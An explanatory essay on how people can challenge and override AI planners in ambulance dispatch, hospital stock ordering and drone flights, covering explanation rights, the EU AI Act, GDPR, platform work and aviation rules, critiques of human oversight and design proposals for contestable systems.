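Huang and Grote add that an organisation can choose which counterfactual to give. In their example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its record of her debts is wrong. An explanation about her debt-to-income ratio might reveal the error, but one about another feature would not. Showing her the record would be simpler and more reliable. Huang and Grote also worry that organisations will select the explanations that suit them, so they propose letting people ask the model several questions of their own. The number of questions has to be limited, because the answers could reveal private data or let someone copy the model.

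Even then, people need to know what to ask. Huang and Grote imagine a man whom a model classifies as at risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. A vegan diet usually causes fatigue through a lack of iron, but he has thalassemia, which tends to cause too much iron. He can use the explanation only if he understands both facts. They suggest that trained case workers could help. A patient's family has time to ask questions but may not know which ones to ask, while a dispatcher knows enough to ask a good question but lacks the time.

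A dispatcher who hears that a lorry has overturned on the ring road has a good reason to change the route, whatever the planner's reasons for choosing it. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, hold that a challenge without an explanation is arbitrary, but that seems too strong for operators. They accept that people can sometimes challenge a system from its outcomes alone, for example if ambulances keep arriving late in one district.

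### Reasons or a good record?

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's influential defence of a right to explanation rests, as Huang and Grote present it, on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy". People need to understand the rules that affect them so that they can plan their lives and object to bad decisions. One of her examples is Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and was turned down for low-skilled service jobs because of personality tests. He could hardly have objected that the tests were irrelevant to the work unless he knew they had counted against him.

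Alex John London, who works on the ethics of medicine and AI, argues that a system's tested reliability matters more than an explanation of how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood its mechanism, because experience showed that it worked. On this view, a hospital choosing between two systems should prefer the more accurate one, even if only the other can be explained.

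Huang and Grote discuss other critics, who object that a right to explanation would hold software to a higher standard than the human institutions it replaces. Some also doubt that laypeople could make much use of the explanations, and would prefer independent bodies to test AI systems for safety, as they do medicines. Huang and Grote reply that this leaves out the individual's ability to act.

The argument from reliability is strongest for the dispatcher. She can't assess a chain of reasons in ten seconds, so a good record on similar calls should count for more than a persuasive message on her screen. The argument is weaker for the stock manager, because a planner that has done well for three ordinary years may have no record in a shortage. He also has time to find out what assumptions the plan was based on and whether they still hold.

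## What rights does the law give operators, workers and the public?

Whether an operator can see the assumptions behind a plan, or change the plan, usually depends on the software and the employer, but the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will soon require high-risk systems to have a working override and a competent person to use it. The Act probably covers the dispatcher's planner but does not seem to cover the stock manager's. It leaves most of the drone supervisor's case to aviation law.

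### What the AI Act requires for operators

The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it, as an ambulance service does. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the provider's part. The provider must design a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
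- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of a deployer, such as an ambulance service. The service must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It must also suspend the system if it has reason to think normal use may create a risk of the kind the Act defines.

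These duties fall on organisations, and dispatchers benefit from them only indirectly. Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff, so a service could probably make a shift supervisor the official overseer and tell dispatchers to follow the planner. A dispatcher who heard about the overturned lorry would then have to reach the supervisor, explain, and get an answer within ten seconds. Article 14 requires oversight to suit the system's risks and context of use, which is a good argument against such an arrangement. But it doesn't set a minimum review time or specify how many wrong plans overseers must catch or how many right ones they may reject. The dispatchers in the earlier example could have had every control on the list and still lost more time than they saved by reviewing every plan.

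The Act is more specific about identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. A deployer may act on such an identification only after at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. No similar rule applies to ambulance dispatch, where a second confirmation would often take too long.

### Which planners are high-risk?

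Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count as high-risk. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu includes systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, and systems used to dispatch emergency services or set dispatch priorities. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interprets the list. The Commission's *Essential Services* and *Critical Infrastructure* pages give examples, some of which resemble the planners in this account.

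| What the system does | High-risk in the Commission's view? |
|---|---|
| Classifies emergency calls by urgency and routes responders | Yes |
| Alerts a call-taker to a life-threatening call in the queue, but leaves the decision to her | Yes |
| Recommends where to send staff during a wildfire | Yes |
| Transcribes an emergency call without classifying it | No |
| Monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Yes |
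| Analyses traffic flow without directly changing how anyone manages it | No |

Software that chooses both the ambulance and its route is therefore very likely to be high-risk. A separate navigation program that only picks the road after dispatch is harder to classify, because "routes responders" might mean choosing a road or only choosing which crew to send. The program's provider could argue that dispatch was already over.

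The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reads the draft as meaning that human intervention does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class, so a provider could not avoid the rules just by having a person press "confirm". Some preparatory tasks are exempt. The European Commission applies this exemption to a tool that interprets weather data before a likely flood or wildfire, where analysts and a commander evaluate the result before they position crews. A dispatch company might try to describe its planner this way, but ten seconds is hardly enough for that kind of evaluation. The Commission also notes that its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

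For road traffic, the Act covers AI that serves as a "safety component". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus, narrowed that term in July 2026. The term now excludes AI used solely for purposes such as convenience or service efficiency, unless a failure would endanger health and safety. In the Braess example, a city system that kept drivers off the new link by controlling the traffic lights would probably count as a safety component, but an app that only suggested another road probably would not, even if it had a large effect on traffic.

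The stock manager's planner fits none of these categories. The Commission's infrastructure examples cover digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity, but not medical supplies. Its examples for essential public services concern decisions about individual people, and it excludes from this category systems that assess companies' claims for reimbursement. The planner makes no decisions about individual patients, although ordering too little infusion fluid for a region's hospitals can do more harm than one bad ambulance route.

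A weaker duty already protects him. Under the Digital Omnibus, every organisation that provides or uses AI must take measures to support its staff's "AI literacy", although it need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. If the planner counts as AI, his employer must therefore do something about training. The planner may count even if it does not learn from data, because the Omnibus's list of AI types includes systems based on "search and optimisation".

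### When the rules start

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including emergency dispatch, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. It cites the late arrival of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

If a provider put a system on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly. This exemption covers every copy of the same model, so in 2029 a private ambulance company could buy another copy of a planner first sold in 2026, with no new duty to give its dispatchers an override. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

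If retraining does not count as a significant change in design, an old planner that learns could keep its exemption even though it behaves quite differently from the version that qualified.

### Can a patient find out why the ambulance went that way?

The European Commission's *Article 86* page describes the right most relevant to the patient. A person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right applies when a deployer bases the decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, the decision has legal effects on the person or "similarly significantly affects" them, and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

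A choice of route has no legal effect, so the patient would have to show that it affected him to a similar degree. A 20-minute delay during a cardiac arrest would surely meet that test, while a three-minute delay with a sprained ankle surely would not. The case is harder if the planner predicted that a route would be three minutes faster and it turned out to be 20 minutes slower. A court that looked at the result would grant the patient an explanation, but one that looked at what was at stake when the dispatcher confirmed the route might not. Looking at the result seems better, because explanations are meant to help people who believe that a decision harmed them.

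The right to an explanation under Article 86 does not cover AI systems in critical infrastructure, which includes road traffic, even though these systems are on the list because their failure could endanger people. Suppose the planner chose a sensible route, but an AI system that controls the traffic lights held the ambulance at three junctions. The patient could ask the ambulance service about the planner, but Article 86 would not entitle him to an explanation from the city about the lights.

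It is also unclear when the right to an explanation under Article 86 starts to apply. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025) from Austria's social affairs ministry, written before the Digital Omnibus, gave the date as 2 August 2026. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, but it did postpone the article that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, and the right covers only high-risk systems. An ambulance service could therefore argue that it legally has no high-risk system to explain until December 2027.

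Even when the right applies, it entitles the patient only to an explanation. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, insists in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. Austria's Sozialministerium, in its *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), describes an explanation as often the first step towards compensation or legal action. The patient needs records to pursue either, and Article 26 generally requires deployers to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months. If a family first asks after seven months, the service may have already deleted them.

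The patient also has to know that a system was used before they can ask about it. Under Article 26, deployers must inform people when they use a listed system to make or help make decisions about them, but the article sets no exact time for this. An ambulance service could hardly do it during a call about chest pain, so a notice afterwards would be more useful.

### The right to contest an automated decision

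Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing of personal data and have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can give their view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

The word "solely" weakens the patient's case, because the service can deny that the decision was automated if a dispatcher confirms each route. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice closed part of this loophole by holding that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. By analogy, a patient might argue that the planner made the decision if dispatchers confirm nearly every route without checking it. But the SCHUFA case involved two separate companies,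 and a court might treat a single ambulance service differently.

An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have little practical effect because the GDPR contains an equivalent right. Article 86 does indeed apply only where EU law does not already provide the same right. But it does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it may help where the GDPR fails, when a dispatcher considered the planner's route and then confirmed it.

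In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, the Court explained what a person can learn about an automated decision. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. Handing over a complex formula is not enough, and neither is describing every step in detail. If the company claims the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the competing interests.

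According to the Court, it may be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. This counterfactual explanation may not show whether the decision was a mistake. It would be even less useful to the ambulance patient, because his personal data are mainly his address and symptoms, while the likely error is in the traffic data. Learning that the ambulance would have taken another road to another address would not help him find that error.

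The GDPR does not help most people affected by the other two planners. A stock order normally contains no patient's personal data, and a drone planner can route a flight over a street without processing any data about its residents.

### Couriers and other workers

The AI Act treats planning a route differently from judging the worker who drives it. DATUREX's *Recital 57*, a reprint of one of the Act's introductory notes, classes as high-risk those systems that allocate tasks on the basis of a worker's behaviour or personal traits. Faegre Drinker (2026), another law firm, says the draft guidelines treat allocation by acceptance rates, punctuality or ratings as high-risk because it affects income and career prospects. Software that puts a courier's 15 stops in order is not obviously covered, but software that gives the best rounds to couriers who rarely depart from the planned order probably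 is.

The firm adds that AI that monitors performance is likely to be high-risk when it systematically evaluates workers. UPS measured its American drivers on whether they followed ORION's route. A European company that used AI to do the same would probably have to meet the high-risk rules from December 2027, though it could still ask drivers to follow the route.

The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive goes further, but only for people who find work through digital labour platforms, such as food delivery apps. The platform must have enough staff to oversee its automated decisions, and those staff must have the authority to override them. The directive also protects these staff from dismissal or discipline for doing that job. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act do not give a dispatcher this protection.

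Couriers on these platforms can ask for an explanation of a decision that an automated system took or supported, if the decision significantly affects them. They can also ask a person to review it, and the platform must answer in writing within two weeks. Decisions about how their work is organised can qualify, so a courier might be able to complain about a planner that regularly schedules impossible delivery times. The answer may come too late to help with that night's delivery, but the complaint could still lead the platform to change the scheduling rule. Only a person may decide to suspend or close a courier's account.

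EU member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Drivers employed by a parcel company will gain these rights only if the company counts as a platform or a member state extends its law to them.

### What must a drone supervisor be able to do?

European aviation law is clearer than the AI Act about the role of a person watching an automated aircraft. It defines the remote pilot of such an aircraft as someone who monitors its course and remains able to intervene and change that course at any time. The EU's operating rules for drones also require the pilot to end a flight if continuing it may put people or property at risk. The planner's low estimate of the risk might affect the drone supervisor's judgement, but if she is the remote pilot and still thinks the gusts could bring the aircraft down on someone, she has a legal duty to stop the flight.

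It is less clear how she can remain able to intervene in six flights at once. A button for each aircraft may satisfy the definition even if she has no time to press two of them. The AI Act will not fill this gap directly, because most of it does not apply to products under aviation law. But the Digital Omnibus requires the European Commission to take the Act's design requirements, including Article 14, into account when it makes certain aviation rules for AI safety components. This instruction to the Commission does not mention the deployer's duty to provide trained and well-supported overseers, which is in another part of the Act.

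The ordinary American rules for small drones, Part 107, require the pilot in command to be able to direct the aircraft, and bar one person from commanding several at once without a waiver. The Federal Aviation Administration's Part 108 proposal of August 2025 would create separate rules for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight. A company would appoint an operations supervisor with overall responsibility, and flight coordinators to oversee the flights. The proposal relies on aircraft that largely fly themselves and respond to simple commands, such as an instruction to land. Under the proposal, a supervisor could reject the route through the rain, but she might have only a few alternatives and could not fly the aircraft by hand.

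### Weapons

The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, and the Platform Work Directive and the drone rules cover civilian activities. The main policy on autonomous weapons for American forces is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not require a person to approve each shot. It also requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, with clear procedures for activating and deactivating the weapon.

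The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Software that only suggests targets is therefore not an autonomous weapon, even if tired analysts approve its suggestions after a glance. This puts the most disputed recent uses of military AI, such as target lists from Maven, outside the directive's strictest reviews. The general law of war still requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and to call off an attack if they find the target is civilian. Those duties applied in Minab whether or not AI had any part in choosing the school.

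Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty. An expert group has been working on possible elements of an agreement for a conference in late 2026. The group decides by consensus, so a few states can block a binding rule. A large majority in the General Assembly supported further talks in December 2024, but that vote places no legal duty on commanders.

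### Does a duty of oversight protect anyone?

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, thinks that rules like Article 14 can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do the checking the policies require. Because the policies are written as if people could do it, he argued, they make faulty systems look safe and legitimate and shift the blame for failures to front-line staff. He proposes that an agency should first have to justify using the algorithm at all, and then show evidence that its form of oversight works.

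*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a stronger claim about the AI Act, that there is "no evidence that it actually works". That goes too far, because human changes to the forecasts raised profits in the second car-parts experiment. But those merchants had time and useful contacts, so the result is weak evidence about a dispatcher who has neither.

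The EDPS agrees with much of Green's diagnosis. In a 2025 paper that offers no legal interpretation, it warns that adding a person does not in itself ensure better results and should not be a way to deflect accountability. In one study it cites, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their experience. This suggests that Article 14's requirement to keep overseers aware of automation bias will not achieve much by itself.

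The paper also describes a case in which overseers had no power. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. An external advisory group could not change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. Article 26 would help with this kind of failure because it requires overseers to have authority, but it would help less when they are afraid to use that authority. The EDPS notes that operators may accept an output they doubt because they fear the consequences of overriding it if it later proves correct.

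The EDPS also warns against assuming that a system will hand unusual cases to a person, since it may have no mechanism for doing so, even when its uncertainty is high. Article 14 requires that people be able to interrupt a system, but does not expressly require the system to alert them when a case needs their attention. So if the traffic feed fails during a flood, the planning system may keep issuing routes that look just like the previous day's.

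Green and the EDPS reach different conclusions. Green wants institutions to bear the burden of proof before they use a system. The EDPS concentrates on improving oversight through design and what it calls a "presumption of automation by default". Under this presumption, where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it acted alone and provide effective oversight accordingly. The EDPS considers oversight effective when human involvement has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. This test is much harder to meet than Article 14's list of abilities, and dispatchers who lose more time than they save would fail it.

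Green's criticism is therefore a persuasive argument against treating an override button as proof of safety. It is a weaker argument against having the button, because the dispatcher who hears about the overturned lorry still needs a way to change the route. The AI Act will make the button compulsory for systems like hers, but neither Article 14 nor Article 26 requires the ambulance service to show that its dispatchers use it well. The service could start to check this by using the logs it will have to keep anyway to compare the routes dispatchers changed with those they left unchanged.

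## How can a planner be built so that a challenge works?

An ambulance service can use logs to learn which overrides helped, but its dispatchers also need a planner that lets an objection take effect before the ambulance makes the disputed turn. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022), the most complete account of how to design for challenges, draws recommendations from 19 academic papers and sorts them into five features of an AI system and six practices for its developers. The table applies the five features to an ambulance service.

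| Feature | Ambulance example |
|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | A second planner, run by another organisation, checks each route, and a person reviews the call if the two disagree |
| Interactive control | The dispatcher can change the route or add a fact that the planner lacks |
| Explanations | The service can say why the planner chose the route and why its rule for choosing is a good one |
| Human review on request | The patient's family can ask someone with the power to change a decision to look at it again |
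| Tools for outside scrutiny | An auditor can see how well the planner performs and how its developers built it |

Before launch, developers should anticipate harm, argue about the design with the people it will affect, and test it with them. They should continue that argument as the system changes. After launch, they should monitor results and learn from corrections. They should also train users and let outside bodies inspect the system throughout.

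Alfrink and colleagues recognise that human intervention can make outcomes worse, so they recommend comparing human-controlled decisions with automated ones. They also warn that a reviewer who sees only what the system shows her may be a poor safeguard.

The framework assumes that people have a fair amount of time to intervene, and the paper says it "probably does not cover" shared control of autonomous vehicles. The paper doesn't test the framework, and many of the papers it draws on didn't test their proposals either. The framework also doesn't specify what the dispatcher's ambulance should do while a disagreement is unresolved, or whose decision stands if nobody settles it in time. But one of its main ideas still applies to her, which is that people don't have to agree on every decision if they have agreed beforehand on how to resolve disagreements.

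### Six ways to intervene

Designers can use Herrmann's six proposed levels of intervention as a list of controls to consider. In the table, the storm delay and the supplier's guarantees are adapted from his examples, and the other examples are invented.

| Level | Drone flight | Stock order |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop and resume | Hold the aircraft until the gusts have passed | Delay one order until a storm has passed |
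| 2. Take over | Steer by hand around a crane | Change the quantity from zero to 300 bags |
| 3. Change data or thresholds for this case | Lower the wind limit for this flight | Record a cancelled delivery and recalculate |
| 4. Explore | Try the northern corridor to see how much battery it uses | Add a ten-day reserve to see how the order changes |
| 5. Set a rule for future cases | Avoid the stadium on match days this month | Hold one supplier's orders until it updates its guarantees |
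| 6. Act on linked processes | Reschedule six flights around the same storm | Adjust several hospitals' deliveries so that none runs out |

A good control can make higher-level interventions take less mental effort. If the dispatcher's screen has a "road blocked" button, she can correct the planner's data with one press, even though this is a level 3 intervention. The planner then uses the correction along with all its other data to find a new route, and it routes other ambulances around the lorry too.

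Herrmann wants everyone affected by an intervention to see when it starts and ends. The ending needs particular care. If the dispatcher marks the ring road as blocked for an hour but the lorry is still there after 70 minutes, the planner will already have started sending ambulances back towards it. Shortly before the hour is up, the software should prompt her to confirm whether the road is clear, and warn crews if nobody answers.

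Herrmann found individual controls of this kind, such as the party setting on a heating system, but no interface that combines all the useful ones. He expects laboratory tests to be difficult, because people intervene in response to rare problems that researchers cannot easily predict or reproduce.

### Arguing with a plan

Some researchers want software to handle a challenge as an argument. In formal argumentation, a graph shows which claims support or attack each other, and a calculation determines how strong each claim is, given the others.

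Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, describe several ways to do the calculation. In one of them, called DF-QuAD, each claim has a starting score b between 0 and 1. For each of its attackers, subtract the attacker's strength from 1, then multiply the results to get A. Do the same with its supporters to get S. If a claim has no attackers, A is 1, and if it has no supporters, S is 1. The claim's strength is then

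b + (1 − b)(A − S) if A is at least S, and b + b(A − S) if A is smaller.

Suppose the plan to take the ring road starts with a strength of 0.5. Two claims support it: the ring road is clear (0.8), and roadworks are slowing traffic in the town centre (0.6). The plan has no attackers, so A is 1, and S is 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Its final strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.08) = 0.96.

The dispatcher now adds the radio report that a lorry has overturned on the ring road, with a score of 0.9. The report attacks the claim that the ring road is clear.

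| Claim | Before the report | Report attacks "the ring road is clear" | Report also attacks the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ring road is clear | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Roadworks are slowing the centre | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A lorry has overturned | – | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Take the ring road | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.37 |

Her attack almost eliminates one reason for the plan, but the plan scores 0.82 because the roadworks still support it. The graph is wrong here, since slow traffic in the centre is no reason to take a blocked road. If the report also attacks the plan directly, the score falls to 0.37. The service could treat any score below 0.5 as a rejection and send the ambulance through the centre.

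If another crew then reports that the lorry has gone, and that report also scores 0.9, it weakens the first report and the plan recovers to 0.90. The result depends as much on the scores as on the arrows. If the original report had scored below about 0.7, it would not have brought the plan below 0.5, so whoever decides how far to trust crews also decides which of their objections can succeed. The scores are not probabilities and do not reflect how much harm each mistake would cause, so a service would still have to consider that harm when it sets the threshold for rejection.

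People can contest a result by adding a claim or changing a starting score. Yin and colleagues study a third method, changing the weights of the arrows. Their algorithm finds which weights to adjust to get a desired result, and it performed well on artificial graphs. This could help a film recommendation service match a viewer's tastes. But someone in an ambulance service could use it to justify a route they already wanted, so the service should treat a change of weights as a change of policy.

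When there is more time, a challenge can be a turn-by-turn argument. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) proposes one between the affected person and a representative of the organisation. Either side can reject an unsupported claim, which forces the other to give a reason. The appeal succeeds if the representative can no longer give a strong enough answer.

In a shortage, a hospital might point out a factual error ("you recorded 400 cartons, but these are bags") or inconsistent treatment ("you supplied another hospital with the same need"). The representative could explain that the planner was minimizing storage costs, but Dignum and colleagues would also require a justification, such as evidence that the order complies with the agreed policy on shortages. They present the framework as an idea that still needs testing. The framework would suit the stock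 manager, who has most of a day, but the dispatcher has time to do little more than press a button that adds a prepared argument.

### Before the first call

The following design for an ambulance service is a proposal that combines these ideas with the evidence on overrides.

The service's medical and operational leaders should set the limits on risk, because they are accountable for the results. The route over the level crossing is usually quicker but occasionally causes a 40-minute wait, so they might allow it for most calls but not for cardiac arrests. They should write the decision down so that nobody later blames a dispatcher for following it.

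The service's leaders should make a constraint absolute only if no time saving could justify breaking it, as with a bridge too weak for an ambulance. Other preferences can add a penalty to the route's score, as left turns do at UPS. Too many absolute rules may leave the planner with no permitted route, so the leaders also need to decide which rules the planner may relax first.

Developers should work with crews and dispatchers to list what the planner's data leaves out, which might include radio reports, street markets and gates locked at night. The list would help a dispatcher recognise when she has information that the planner lacks. The most common items can become buttons on her screen.

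### During the call

Showing the dispatcher the route earlier may help more than making her react faster. She has ten seconds to challenge a route that first appears as the ambulance approaches the junction. If the planner shows the route when it assigns a crew, and the crew takes 45 seconds to reach the vehicle and set off, she has nearly a minute.

The planner should flag routes that differ from what experienced dispatchers usually choose, and routes that would be hard to reverse. A wrong turn in the town centre may delay a crew by a minute, but wrongly joining a ring road with no exit for five kilometres forces a long detour. The service also has to limit the number of flags, or dispatchers will start dismissing them.

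A flag should prompt the dispatcher for a fact instead of an opinion. "Do you know of anything blocking the ring road?" is more useful than "Do you accept this route?" The dispatcher can answer by pressing "lorry", "flood" or "closed bridge". The dispatcher should also be able to override the planner without choosing from the list, because the list will never cover everything.

Asking for a fact can pay off even if dispatchers catch fewer wrong plans. In the earlier example, 20 of 100 flagged plans were wrong, and dispatchers caught 12 of them but also rejected 16 right ones, for a net gain of 126 minutes. Suppose the question lowers those figures to 10 and 4. The gain would then be

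10 × 20 − 4 × 4 − 100 × 0.5 = 134 minutes.

The dispatchers miss two more wrong plans, but they also avoid 12 mistaken overrides.

The ambulance needs a safe way to make progress while the dispatcher is deciding, because standing still would delay every flagged call. If both routes start along the same street, the crew can set off and receive the final choice on the way. If the routes separate at the station gate, waiting for the decision would delay the ambulance, so the planner should flag the route before the crew is ready.

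The service must also decide in advance whose decision stands when time runs out. If the dispatcher doesn't answer, the crew should follow the planner, because it is right on most calls. If she names a fact or uses the free override, her route should replace the planner's on the crew's screen, so that they never see conflicting instructions. If the crew find the road blocked, they should choose another way and report it, because only they can see what is in front of them.

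### After the call

The service should record the planned route, the data behind it, what the dispatcher saw, any objection and its reason, and how long the journey took. Alfrink and colleagues also want organisations to record the state of the model and the rules in force at the time. Otherwise, a reviewer might rerun the call on a retrained planner and wrongly conclude that the planner never proposed the original route.

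Someone other than the dispatcher should then review every override and a random sample of other decisions. The reviewer should first judge each decision without knowing how the journey turned out, since a bad outcome can make a sensible decision look careless. Afterwards, the reviewer should see the travel time, which helps to show whether the planner's estimates were accurate.

The planner should learn only from confirmed corrections. Alfrink and colleagues mention systems that learn directly from rejected predictions, but such systems would also learn their users' mistakes. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) warns that biased feedback can worsen the bias already in a system's training data. If dispatchers started avoiding the level crossing after one highly publicised delay, a planner that learned from every override would avoid it too. On the earlier figures,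 the service would then lose 1,450 minutes per thousand calls without anyone having decided to accept that loss.

### What the organisation has to provide

The dispatcher needs written authority to change a route, and her managers must not penalise a reasoned override that turns out badly. Herrmann expects many employees to reject an AI system's result only if their organisation protects or encourages them. Managers can still retrain someone who repeatedly overrides good plans without a reason. They should also count the times a dispatcher had a decisive fact and did not use it, because otherwise accepting every plan would be the safest choice for her career.

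Staffing also has to allow for storms, when flags increase and dispatchers have the least time for them. The service could call in extra reviewers or raise the threshold for a flag. It should choose in advance. Otherwise, flags could go unanswered and fewer calls would be reviewed, much as with a higher threshold, but chance would decide which ones.

Someone must also be responsible for fixing the fault. One company may supply the map, another the traffic feed and a third the planner, so it can be unclear who should answer a challenge. *From Stem to Stern* (Balayn, Pi and colleagues, 2024) discusses this as the "many hands" problem. An ambulance service could make one manager responsible for answering every objection, and write deadlines for corrections into its suppliers' contracts. The dispatcher then doesn't have to find out which company put the roadworks on the wrong street.

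### When the challenge comes from outside

Alfrink and colleagues recommend letting affected people challenge decisions as a group and publishing individual appeals so that others can compare their treatment. A family whose ambulance came late would see only its own case, which may be bad luck. Twenty late ambulances in the same district are much better evidence that something is wrong with the planner.

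Emergency services sometimes need to overrule another organisation's planner immediately. During the San Francisco power cut, dispatchers spent two hours and 36 minutes on 31 calls to Waymo, mostly on hold. A California law that took effect on 1 July 2026 requires, according to the text on FindLaw, that a remote operator answer an emergency official's call within 30 seconds. The operator must also be able to immobilise the vehicle, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs. If Waymo had answered each of the 31 calls within 30 seconds, dispatchers would have waited at most 15 and a half minutes in total to reach someone.

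The law also lets emergency officials, including dispatchers, send a "geofencing message" that directs driverless vehicles to leave or avoid an area. One message can redirect a fleet, so the dispatcher doesn't have to make a separate call about every car. The message must state how long the restriction initially lasts, and officials can extend it. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says that companies may have their permits limited or suspended if their vehicles violate a restriction.

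These deadlines apply only to the company's response. The company has two minutes to instruct its fleet, but the law sets no deadline for clearing the area. A car stuck in traffic may take much longer to leave, and a disabled car can't leave by itself. In those cases, the operator's duty to let an official move the vehicle matters more. Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026) adds that companies must tell first responders how to remove a vehicle from the road.

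Another new rule is closer to a test of results. *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that the rule will penalise companies whose vehicles cause an obstruction for more than 30 minutes. A 25-minute obstruction would not trigger the penalty, even though that is a long time for a patient in cardiac arrest.

*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* describes Kaminski and Urban's distinction between a contestation "rule", which sets out the details of a challenge in advance, and a "standard", which gives people a right to challenge and leaves the details for later. A standard can adapt to unforeseen cases, but fixed deadlines are useful here because a dispatcher with an ambulance stuck behind a stalled car has no time to find out what a "prompt" answer means.

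Regulators can also overrule a planner across a whole road network. In November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). The company linked the stoppage to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Such an order can prevent a repeated error that passengers and dispatchers could not correct trip by trip, but it also prevents every freeway trip the cars would have made safely.

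### Measuring whether challenges work

An ambulance service could track four measures, each of which can mislead if managers look at it alone.

| Measure | How to obtain it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults caught | Put known errors into simulated calls | A dispatcher who rejects every plan catches them all |
| Mistaken overrides | Estimate how long the planner's route would have taken | The estimate may rely on the same faulty map |
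| Time to a ruling | Compare the time of each answer with the end of the review window | A quick refusal scores as well as a careful answer |
| Objections that change the system | Trace each objection to any correction that followed | Some sound objections do not require a correction |

The service should plant the faults in simulations, since a wrong route on a real call could harm a patient. It will need many faults to estimate how often dispatchers catch them. If dispatchers catch 12 out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. With 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. The simulations should also include good plans that look odd, to measure how many of those dispatchers reject. Dispatchers may still be more alert in a simulation than near the end of a night shift.

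For ordinary patient transport, where a few minutes matter less, the service could measure mistaken overrides more directly. When a driver objects that a route is slow, the service could choose at random between her route and the planner's, then compare travel times. It should exclude safety objections and tell drivers about the trial beforehand.

The share of rulings that arrive before the route becomes irreversible is a better measure than the average time to a ruling, which can hide how many arrive in time. If nine objections each get an answer in five seconds and one takes two minutes, the average is 16.5 seconds, although nine of the ten answers may have arrived in time.

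The last measure also needs careful interpretation. Suppose dispatchers make 200 objections in a year and reviewers uphold 60. Of those, 45 lead to a corrected map, constraint or rule, and the other 15 concern one-off events such as the overturned lorry. Only 22.5% of objections lead to a correction, but that includes every upheld objection that needed one. If the same map error caused 30 of the 45, the service was probably too slow to fix it.

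### Stock orders and drone missions

The same stages apply to the other two planners, but the holding action and the default should be different.

| | Stock order | Drone mission |
|---|---|---|
| Limit set beforehand | Smallest reserve for each hospital | Highest wind speed and areas to avoid |
| Reason to flag a plan | No order during a shortage | A route close to the wind limit |
| Missing fact to ask for | Any cancelled delivery or sudden need | Any local weather or event on the ground |
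| Holding action | Ask the supplier to keep stock available until tomorrow | Circle in calm air or land at a prepared site |
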